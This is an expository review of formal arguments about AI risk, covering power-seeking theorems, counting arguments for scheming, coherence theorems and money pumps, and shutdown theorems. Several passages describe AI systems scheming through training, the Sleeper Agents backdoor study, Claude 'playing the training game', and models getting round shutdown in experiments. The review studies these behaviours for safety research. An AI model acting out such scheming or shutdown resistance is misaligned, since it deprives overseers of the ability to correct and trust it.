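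Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They called a way of making decisions "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings can redirect it. In their example, Pac-Man can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each arrangement of these numbers that makes death best corresponds to two others that make a fruit best, so Pac-Man survives in four of the six arrangements. More generally, if each setting that leads to the first set of outcomes corresponds to n distinct settings that lead to the second, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second as to the first.

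This covers many more systems, but it also shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a procedure that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. In the robot example, such a procedure would avoid shutdown three times out of four, only because three of the four end states are jobs. By their definition, it tends to seek power.

Their more interesting argument is about which systems developers will want. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward could redirect it to anything outside that room. Better algorithms explore more, so developers can redirect them to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that impressive algorithms will generally be retargetable, and that capable ones will therefore learn to seek power under most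 settings of the reward.

This partly answers the charge of motivational inertness, because developers do change reward settings, whereas nobody shuffles the values of a finished agent. But developers don't choose the settings at random, so "most settings" is still not a probability. Turner and Tadepalli wrote that their results are not a concern if the AI is aligned, and do not apply if its decision-making is not retargetable. The Dreamland problem also affects their theorem as much as the earlier ones, since adding harmless outcomes would make most settings lead to those outcomes.

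### How later formal work narrowed the claim

Two philosophers have since asked what we can predict about an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. According to Thorstad's summary, J. Dmitri Gallow argues in "Instrumental Divergence" that if we assume little about an AI system's designers, we can expect the system to be biased only towards preserving options, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. These biases do not include one towards power over humans. Gallow pointed out that disempowering humanity might even remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

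In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) was more sympathetic to the original idea, but he agreed with critics that nobody had yet found a satisfactory general way to formalise it. The existing theorems assume too much about an agent's goals, such as that it adds up rewards over time, or about its situation, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's walls between regions. Tarsney instead used decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent can rank the outcomes in any way, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he treated every way of reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes as equally likely and ruled out no utility function in advance.

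Tarsney concluded that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that it often cannot rank an agent's options. A small example, not his, shows how this can happen. Suppose one action leads to outcome *b* for certain and another gives an even chance of *a* or *c*. If the three outcomes have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, the certain outcome is better in two-thirds of the possible assignments. If the utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, the gamble is better in two-thirds. We therefore can't say which action is better under most goals without knowing whether the agent's middle outcome is nearly as good as its best or nearly as bad as its worst.

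The prediction becomes stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. We can scale every goal so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If an attempt to gain absolute power succeeds with probability *p*, and success lets the agent bring about any outcome, the attempt has an expected utility of at least *p* for every goal. When *p* is 0.95, the attempt is the better choice for every goal whose safe alternative scores less than 0.95. When *p* is 0.1, this reasoning covers only goals whose safe alternative scores less than 0.1. The argument therefore fits worries about vastly superhuman systems much better than worries about systems that would probably fail.

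The phrase "any outcome it likes" relies on a bridge principle that may be false. If an outcome includes how it came about, a violent takeover cannot lead to a future in which humans freely stayed in charge. An agent that ranks this future first would not score 1 by taking over, even if it were certain to succeed. This exception covers the goals that developers hope to instil, so the argument still depends on how often they fail. Tarsney was unsure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe, and said he aimed only to partially vindicate one of its premises.

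### Proofs, titles and caveats

Tarsney's conclusion is more useful than the informal claim because it indicates when to expect power-seeking and when not to. Shah's college example was the same kind of progress. Formal work has also separated avoiding shutdown from gaining resources, and exposed the assumption that an agent's goal is like a random draw. Thorstad reached his three-way distinction in ordinary prose, but he needed the theorems to build Dreamland, which depends on their exact method of counting.

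The overstatement came mostly from the words around the mathematics. Turner and colleagues used "most" for a vote that can end in a tie and "power" for average attainable reward. Their discussion section said that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", then cautioned a little later that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Unlike in Pfleiderer's chameleon models, the strong and modest claims appeared side by side in one paper, so readers who reached the caveat had no excuse for repeating the stronger claim.

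Not everyone who repeated the results included their conditions. One advocate told an audience that a system optimising any of a large class of objectives has "a strong reason" to reach states with many more options. He did not mention the symmetries that the theorems require, and his summary prompted the forum critic to list the theorems' limits.

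## Counting arguments and the choice of what to count

In a counting argument, someone infers that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it than to its alternatives. Readers of the power-seeking theorems may draw such an inference from the permuted rewards. A more disputed counting argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later.

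Suppose a system wants to make as many paperclips as possible over the next century and knows that it is in training. The training process will alter it if it neglects its tasks, but by doing them well it may keep its goal and eventually get a chance to act on it. The same reasoning would work for a system that wanted to calculate digits of pi or breed sheep. All these systems would earn high reward, as would a system that just wants to do its tasks well, so we couldn't tell them apart by reward alone.

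Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses two versions of the resulting argument. In the strict version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current round of training. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all.

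If 990 out of 1,000 high-reward goals would lead to scheming, the strict version puts the chance of scheming at 99 per cent. The hazy version gives no figure, and Carlsmith admitted it was "not especially principled". Both versions assume that behaving well in training would help a schemer achieve its goal later. Carlsmith thought some version of the counting argument lay behind most of the other arguments for scheming he knew of.

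### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion. A neural network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but it can overfit by doing almost anything outside the training set. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and the strict argument implies that training should nearly always produce one.

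Their example was a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million other problems right, but real networks trained on this task learn to solve problems that were not in their training data.

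Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. On a task where guessing would score 50 per cent, they found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new data. Ordinary training ended at a nearby network that scored 98.5 per cent, so training was not a random draw from the networks that fit the data.

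Belrose and Pope traced the flaw in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all outcomes the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 per cent chance. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but nobody has designed AI training to pick each goal equally often.

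They concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The comparison with overfitting cannot justify such a low figure, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad does not show that scheming is unlikely. To support the figure, they relied on a few brief points about what networks tend to learn. One was that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This is relevant evidence, but a general tendency of networks is not enough to establish a figure as low as 0.1 per cent.

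The pseudonymous essayist Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, applied the objection to older claims about the space of all possible minds. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a million bits can specify 2^1,000,000 different minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This supports the claim that a dangerous mind is possible. Gyges argued that calling one likely requires imagining a mind drawn at random, as Goertzel did when he listed the claims behind the Singularity Institute's view. Gyges compared this to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and developers similarly start from existing AI systems and human-produced data.

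This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the space. But a process can be far from random and still produce something harmful, as evolution did with smallpox. Gyges also argued that the case for near-certain doom has always been essentially a counting argument. That is harder to show, because Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from a comparison with evolution, which is a claim about how training works.

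### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting can mislead us in one case and still be reasonable in another. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants gives a 91 per cent chance that he went to a Chinese one. We then learn that on another outing heLayed golf when he could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have misled us about that outing, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change our minds much about the restaurant. We would have more reason to change our minds if we had seen Bob go out of his way to find Mexican food in another city.

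To use overfitting as evidence against scheming, then, someone has to identify a bias in training that explains why networks generalise and also works against schemers. Carlsmith considered a bias towards systems that behave similarly in training and on new data. But a schemer has the same goal in both situations, so this bias may not work against it. He also considered a bias towards simplicity, but some people argue that schemers are simpler than the alternatives.

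The reply works against the 0.1 per cent figure, but Bob's choice is an easier case than AI training. A thousand Chinese restaurants are evidence that people in the city like Chinese food, whereas a long list of possible goals is no evidence that training favours any of them. Bob might also choose a cuisine first and then a restaurant, which would give Chinese food a probability of 1/3. Carlsmith conceded in a footnote that the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. There is at least an obvious way to count restaurants, but nobody has proposed an equally obvious way to count the "ways" of becoming a schemer.

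He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, most people would spread their suspicion fairly evenly, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. Belrose and Pope had rejected the principle without explaining what should replace it in such cases.

### Counting programs instead of functions

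Hubinger agreed that counting functions does not work, but denied that he had ever argued that way. As an exercise for his critics, he gave an argument about a learner whose training data lie on a straight line. It says that there is only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points and behave differently elsewhere, so the learner will memorise. Belrose and Pope would reject the step from "more ways" to "more likely". Hubinger accepted that step but rejected the claim that there is only one way to learn the line, because many programs draw the same line. One can take the shortest such program and add comments or other code that does nothing.

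A small example shows the effect of this padding. Suppose three switches control a lamp, so there are eight possible settings, and training covers six of them. The lamp could be on or off in each of the other two, so four rules fit everything the learner has seen. One of these is the rule the designers intended, and if we count rules, it has a probability of 1/4.

Now suppose that the shortest programs for the four rules are 3, 5, 6 and 6 bits long. We store each program in a six-bit file, and the computer ignores anything after the program ends. The 3-bit program leaves three bits free, so eight different files contain it. The 5-bit program leaves one bit free, so two files contain it. The 6-bit programs leave no bits free, so each has one file. Altogether there are 12 files.

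| Length of program | Number of files | Probability if we count rules | Probability if we count files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 bits | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 6 bits | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 6 bits | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

With the same training data and the same arithmetic, the intended rule's probability rises from 1/4 to 2/3 if it has the 3-bit program and falls to 1/6 if it has the 5-bit program.

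Counting files gives the same result as weighting each program by 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, and dividing by the total weight. This is a prior, a weighting of possibilities that we fix before considering the evidence at hand. Hubinger used a more general version, the universal prior, which assumes that a computer reads its program from a tape of random bits. One tape in 8 begins with any given 3-bit program, and one in 32 with any given 5-bit program.

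Belrose objected that this was not indifference, because it gives short programs a huge advantage. Hubinger answered that the advantage follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the lamp example, both descriptions are right, because giving all files equal weight gives the rules unequal weight. We cannot determine by mathematics alone whether a real learner is more like someone picking a file or someone picking a rule.

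The lengths also depend on the programming language. The intended rule might have the 3-bit program in a language with a short command for it, and the 5-bit program in another. Belrose and Pope had similarly argued that if "simple" means "has a short description", then simple hypotheses are likely only if the language already gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses.

### Applying the weights to scheming

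Counting files explains how a learner could avoid overfitting. A short rule leaves free space that a table of memorised answers would take up, so many more files contain the rule than the table. Whether the same weighting favours schemers depends on how much longer a schemer's program would be than a non-schemer's.

Suppose there are 2^k possible scheming goals, each as long to write down as the intended goal, and that a schemer's program needs m extra bits to work out that it is in training and plan around that. The odds of getting a schemer instead of the intended system are then 2^(k − m) to 1. With 1,024 scheming goals (k = 10), the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a schemer if m is 8, a probability of 80 per cent, and 32 to 1 against if m is 15, a probability of about 3 per cent.

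These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k or m for a real network. People who expect scheming may argue that m is close to zero, because a capable system already needs to understand its situation and plan ahead to do its ordinary work. They may also argue that a schemer can have a shorter goal than the intended system, since almost any goal will do. Carlsmith thought this advantage was probably less important than the extra reasoning that scheming requires. So the formula identifies two quantities that people would need to estimate, but it does not show whether scheming is likely.

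### The exchange about symbols

The argument in the comments then turned to whether formalism was helping. Hubinger wrote that he was "very skeptical of hand-wavy arguments about simplicity that don't have formal mathematical backing", because it is easy to go wrong without it. He admitted that applying such theory to real AI systems was "quite fraught", but thought that dropping the mathematics would make the problem worse. Belrose answered that an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than none. She also thought her own argument had a formal basis, since there is a rigorous literature on the kinds of function that networks favour.

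Hubinger's standard surprised another critic, because most of Hubinger's own reasoning about simplicity seemed either hand-wavy or supported in name only by symbols that had little to do with real networks. In a talk, for instance, Hubinger had compared types of AI system to religious figures and counted essentially one Christ but several Martin Luthers. Hubinger replied that a talk is not the place for the most formal version of an argument, and that the informal versions were not his reasons for believing the conclusion. He said it was fair to object that he had not written up anything more careful and formal, but that he had limited time and was focusing on other work.

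The critic complained that the symbols in Hubinger's comments only restated his intuitions, such as the assumption that the length of a description is related to what a network learns, and made his claims harder to evaluate. The critic had never seen formality help an argument about scheming, rather than obscure it or give it "unearned credibility".

Hubinger's answer was more modest than his opening remark. He said he had meant the formalism only as a way to avoid mistakes, such as counting a line once and its alternatives many times, and not as strong evidence for scheming. He compared it to a proof-checker, which can check whether an argument is "sound" but not whether its assumptions are true. Logicians would call such an argument "valid". The difference matters here because a sound argument must also have true assumptions, and the critic was objecting to the assumptions.

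When the critic asked whether the hand-wavy arguments were good reasons to expect scheming, Hubinger said they were valid if interpreted properly but easy to misinterpret. The critic urged him to write clearer ones, since people were making significant life choices based on their beliefs about scheming. Hubinger said he was too busy with experiments, but would be glad if someone else did it and might encourage some of his mentees to try.

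Each of them was right about something different. The formalism exposed a real mistake, and the lamp example shows how large that mistake's effect can be. But a reader who saw the universal prior in a discussion of scheming could easily assume that someone had calculated how much probability it assigns to schemers, which nobody in the thread had done. In another branch, one of the essay's authors said they knew of no actual mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming. Hubinger pointed to a simple formulation in his own comment, but agreed that little good formal analysis had been written down, and said that most of what he had published concerned sycophancy.

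### From programs to real networks

A draft of Belrose and Pope's essay inspired Turner to write a memo for a retreat in 2024. He argued that the counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that scaling up AI systems, training them to predict text and lightly adjusting them using human ratings will turn them into schemers. He also criticised his own theorems, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

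Turner thought the mistake was to count functions instead of the settings of a network's parameters that produce each function. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many different settings can make a network behave identically. These settings play the same role as files in the lamp example. Turner cited some evidence that the share of settings that produce a function predicts well how likely training is to find it. A better counting argument would therefore have to estimate what share of the settings leads to scheming.

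Hubinger did not object to counting parameter settings but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively, and Turner agreed. Belrose would not have called this a counting argument, because it would use the actual distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters instead of the principle of indifference. She pointed to mathematical models that approximate how very wide networks learn. Hubinger said he liked this sort of argument but that it was hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception, and he did not produce an argument that did so when she challenged him to.

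Formalising the argument therefore settled one point and clarified what was still in dispute. None of the participants now defended a uniform count over functions, and Carlsmith had never endorsed the strict version. They still disagreed about how training weights the possibilities, and that weighting is an input in every formal version. This is still progress, because "there are more schemers" sounds like a claim one could establish by thinking about goals, whereas the share of parameter settings that leads to scheming is a fact about networks. It required little mathematics, since Turner explained the distinction between functions and parameters in a few sentences of prose.

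Turner also thought that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets". One reader asked where the low probability came from if nobody knew what training favours. Another accepted his main point but put the chance of scheming from scaling and light adjustment at about 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. No calculation in the discussion could narrow that gap. Turner had limited his claim to systems that developers do not deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter described very long training that rewards a system for achieving outcomes in many settings, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he still did not find it obvious that it would lead to disaster by default.

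Hubinger preferred experimental evidence. In *Sleeper Agents*, he and his colleagues trained models to reason deceptively and then gave them safety training. He reported that the deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but survived in large ones, and at first he claimed this disproved that training would naturally remove it. A critic objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the deception in, so the result might not apply to deception that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was too strong a word but still considered the evidence strong. The experiment gives evidence about whether scheming would last once it appeared, but much less about how often it would appear.

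Later observations of Claude bear more directly on that. In *deceptive alignment and homuncularity*, one critic of the scheming argument acknowledged that Claude had been "playing the training game", at least in its private reasoning. This means doing what training rewards in order to serve some further purpose. The critic still saw no danger in training a model only to predict text. The critic had expected such behaviour mainly after intensive training on long tasks or when someone gave a model explicit goals, but accepted some blame for not having said so at the time.

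## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will pursue goals

The power-seeking theorems and the counting arguments both assume that an advanced AI system will have goals and pursue them consistently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have defended something close to this assumption with results about rational choice. Roughly, they argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and others can exploit it. They infer that a sufficiently capable AI would avoid such losses and will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers add that a maximiser is likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

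This argument relies on coherence theorems, which in the broad sense are proofs that an agent must either act as if maximising expected utility or break some stated condition of rationality. The best known comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Nobody in this debate doubts their proof, but people disagree about what it implies for machines.

### The theorem's four conditions

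The theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. We can represent the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
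- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of X to a 50 per cent chance of Y when the other 50 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. So no outcome can be so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of an improvement.

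"Represent" means that we can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. The numbers describe the agent's choices, and the agent need not calculate anything. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice between them.

None of the four conditions is about exploitation or loss. Applying the theorem to AI requires a separate argument that an advanced system would meet the conditions, usually a money-pump argument.

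### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. It starts with A and 10 units, and it will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 to swap A for C | C | 9 |
| Pays 1 to swap C for B | B | 8 |
| Pays 1 to swap B for A | A | 7 |

After a full circle, the agent has A again and is 3 units poorer. Its strategy is "dominated", meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping A) is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with slices of pizza and a penny. In Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, a traveller pays for three $50 taxi rides around San Francisco Bay and ends up where they started.

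An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple pump. Suppose refusing a swap ends the trading. When the agent holds C, it can foresee that accepting B would lead it to accept A and leave it with A and 7 units. It would rather have C and 9 units, so it refuses B. Philosophers therefore look for pumps that work even on agents that know every trade in advance, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offered one for each of the four conditions.

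Yudkowsky also described a money pump for agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with both probabilities halved. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of *v*, the first preference requires 0.9*v* to be less than 1 and the second requires it to be more than 1.

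To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagined a coin toss. The person gets nothing on heads, and on tails gets whichever prize a switch is set to, either a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at $1 million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it, preferring a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, the person now prefers the certain $1 million and pays a second penny to move the switch back.

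Yudkowsky concluded that many theorems act like "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". In a footnote, he described his own demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He thought the real argument was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but he did not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

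Yudkowsky's claim about AI on Arbital was also more careful than most summaries of it. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real system, so he claimed only that humans should not expect to predict any particular large violation in advance, because an advanced agent could find and remove any that humans can spot. He allowed for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do not leave the agent worse off, and wrote that a safe way of developing AI should not use coherence as a "load bearing premise" without further safeguards.

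### Utility functions over whole histories

The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that powerful agents should look coherent to us. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he objected that we cannot predict from this what they will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

A robot that makes three moves, each to the left or the right, has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, left, we can assign that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, and the robot has done the best it could. We can do the same for any of the other seven, so learning that the robot maximises a utility function doesn't rule out anything it might do. Likewise, the agent in the money pump, which trades in a circle and loses 3 units, has lost nothing by its own standards if it gives that history the highest utility.

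Shah later also argued that a good case for AI risk should hold even in a universe where an AI can predict everything perfectly. Such an AI has no use for probabilities, so little remains of the theorem except transitivity. It would be strange if catastrophe followed from transitivity alone.

To get a prediction, we have to limit what the utility function can depend on. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, did this with a model in which the agent's values concern only the state of the world at some final time. If the agent in the money pump cares only about what it ends up with, and prefers more money to less, then finishing with A and 7 units is worse than finishing with A and 10. Trading in a circle is now a mistake, but only because we restricted the agent's values to final states. Applying this to a real AI takes a bridge principle that the system cares about results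 and not about how it gets them, which would be false of a system that keeps promises for their own sake.

### An agent that cannot compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step, the claim that agents must meet the four conditions to avoid being exploited. Posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he used "coherence theorem" more narrowly, to mean a proof that any agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He found no such proof among the results other writers had cited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose whatever happens, but do not constrain preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness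 and transitivity.

One reader compared Thornley's title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. This is a fair complaint about the title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem in the broad sense. But the argument about AI still fails, because an agent can violate one of the theorem's four conditions without ever losing anything.

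In Thornley's example, a person who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. A gap differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot as soon as we add a dollar to it.

A money pump for completeness, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, is meant to exploit such gaps. In this version, the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has a gap between the album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar.

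```
Choice 1
├── keep the egg and the dollar
└── give them up
    └── Choice 2
        ├── take the album
        └── take the egg alone
```

The agent might give up the egg and the dollar, since it does not prefer them to the album. It might then take the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to that either, and so lose a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to do this, and it can avoid the loss by following a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, if it gives up the egg and the dollar, it must then take the album.

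Thornley also argued that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y and leaves only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. The policy forbids Y only because the agent likes Y less than X, so by transitivity the agent likes Z less than X too. An agent that planned ahead would have seen that both Y and Z were worse than X, and would not have turned X down.

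Gustafsson had ruled out policies like this with the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The egg and the dollar together are no longer available, so they cannot make it irrational to take the egg alone. Thornley replied that the argument about AI is a prediction, not a standard of rationality. Using Gustafsson's money pump would therefore require showing that advanced AI systems will ignore the options they have turned down, and a system that remembers those options has a good reason not to ignore them.

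Some readers doubted that the policy makes much practical difference. One pointed out that after enough choices, an agent with a memory will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Another challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful AI that had incomplete preferences and did not seem foolish.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Bales as challenging the idea that artificial agents can be represented as maximising goals. Thornley, who had received a draft of Bales's paper, noted that Bales's view of money pumps differed somewhat from his own. People can therefore question the conclusion about AI without agreeing on what is wrong with money pumps.

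### Pressure towards coherence

Defenders have mostly replied that they never needed a logical guarantee. Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments give reason to expect pressure on AI systems to pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as "technically sound" but argues that he missed a connection between coherence and goals.

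Arbital describes where the pressure towards coherence could come from. A system that notices it has spent $150 on taxis and ended up where it started may change how it chooses. Its programmers may also step in to avoid paying for the taxis, and training will tend to weaken behaviour that earns less reward. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky gave a 75 per cent chance that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have gone through strong, general optimisation of this kind.

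A defender in the comments on Shah's post applied this to the trick with histories. In reinforcement learning, rewards are usually based on later outcomes, so a system would be penalised for running in circles, and a preference for circular histories would not survive training. Another commenter replied that the argument has to explain why the system cares about outcomes, and that its second part is the claim that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. He agreed that training on outcomes could supply the explanation, and that developers already train AI systems this way. But that explanation is a claim about training, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

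The pressure to be consistent is also uneven. Training or competition would quickly weed out a trading program that kept paying to trade its way back to where it started. A program with Thornley's policy loses nothing in the tree above, so a pressure that acts only on losses would not remove it. Being consistent also takes effort. One critic asked people to put consistent values on projects, found their answers inconsistent and the exercise laborious, and now uses shortcuts for most of his decisions.

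A more modest defence is that the theorems help people see what they have to explain. One defender said that if a theorem's conditions seem reasonable, we should expect its conclusion, and if the conclusion seems too strong, we should ask which condition fails. Shah could accept this, because he also thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals. He didn't think von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was a reason to expect this.

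### Theorems about shutdown

Thornley used the theorems in this second way when he looked for an AI that would let people switch it off. In a 2024 paper, he proved a theorem about an agent that can make it more or less likely that someone will press its shutdown button, or leave the button alone. Turner and colleagues counted reward functions in their result on shutdown, whereas Thornley's theorem is about a single agent's preferences. He assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead, and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

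For example, suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance that the button is pressed is 50 per cent if the agent does nothing, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to press the button itself. The expected values of these options are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it tries to prevent a press. If it valued carrying on at only 2, the expected values would be 3, 2.2 and 3.8, and it would try to press the button.

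Thorstad accepted the proof but argued that it leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. Suppose that the agent values a catastrophe at −1,000, and that after the request it believes carrying on has a 1 per cent chance of causing one. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. This is less than 4, the value of shutting down, so by the same theorem the agent will try to get itself shut down. It will do so whenever it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 0.6 per cent. An agent that respects human wishes may also dislike defiance itself, which violates the assumption that it cares only about consequences.

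This works only if the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss, and people who worry about misaligned AI expect that it might not. Thorstad replies that they have to state and defend that assumption, because it is much stronger than saying the agent will not always do what we want. Thornley's theorem, like the coherence theorems, takes the agent's preferences as given, but the disagreement about risk is largely over what those preferences will be.

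Thorstad made a similar complaint about Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it. He cited evidence that neural networks learn general features that carry over to new situations, and argued that a system could learn to honour shutdown requests in this way.

Experiments suggest that whether a model resists shutdown depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three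 leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. None of the tasks involved a catastrophe, so the results are weak evidence about an AI with a strong reason to resist.

Thornley's own solution gives up completeness. The agent has preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths, so it has no reason to prolong its operation. He and his colleagues trained agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making short and long games equally likely.

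Thorstad objected that such agents give up value. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 10, an agent that picks between them at random and collects every coin in the game it picks gets a perfect score on both measures. Yet it averages only 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 10. Thornley's team acknowledged the problem. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown when it matters, which cannot be determined from the theorems.

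### When the objections came

Chang published her money pump for completeness in 1997. Thornley traced the claim that agents are exploitable unless they maximise expected utility to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which left out completeness. Shah's objection followed in 2018 and Thornley's in 2023. Thornley remarked that people could have found the mistake just by looking up the cited theorems.

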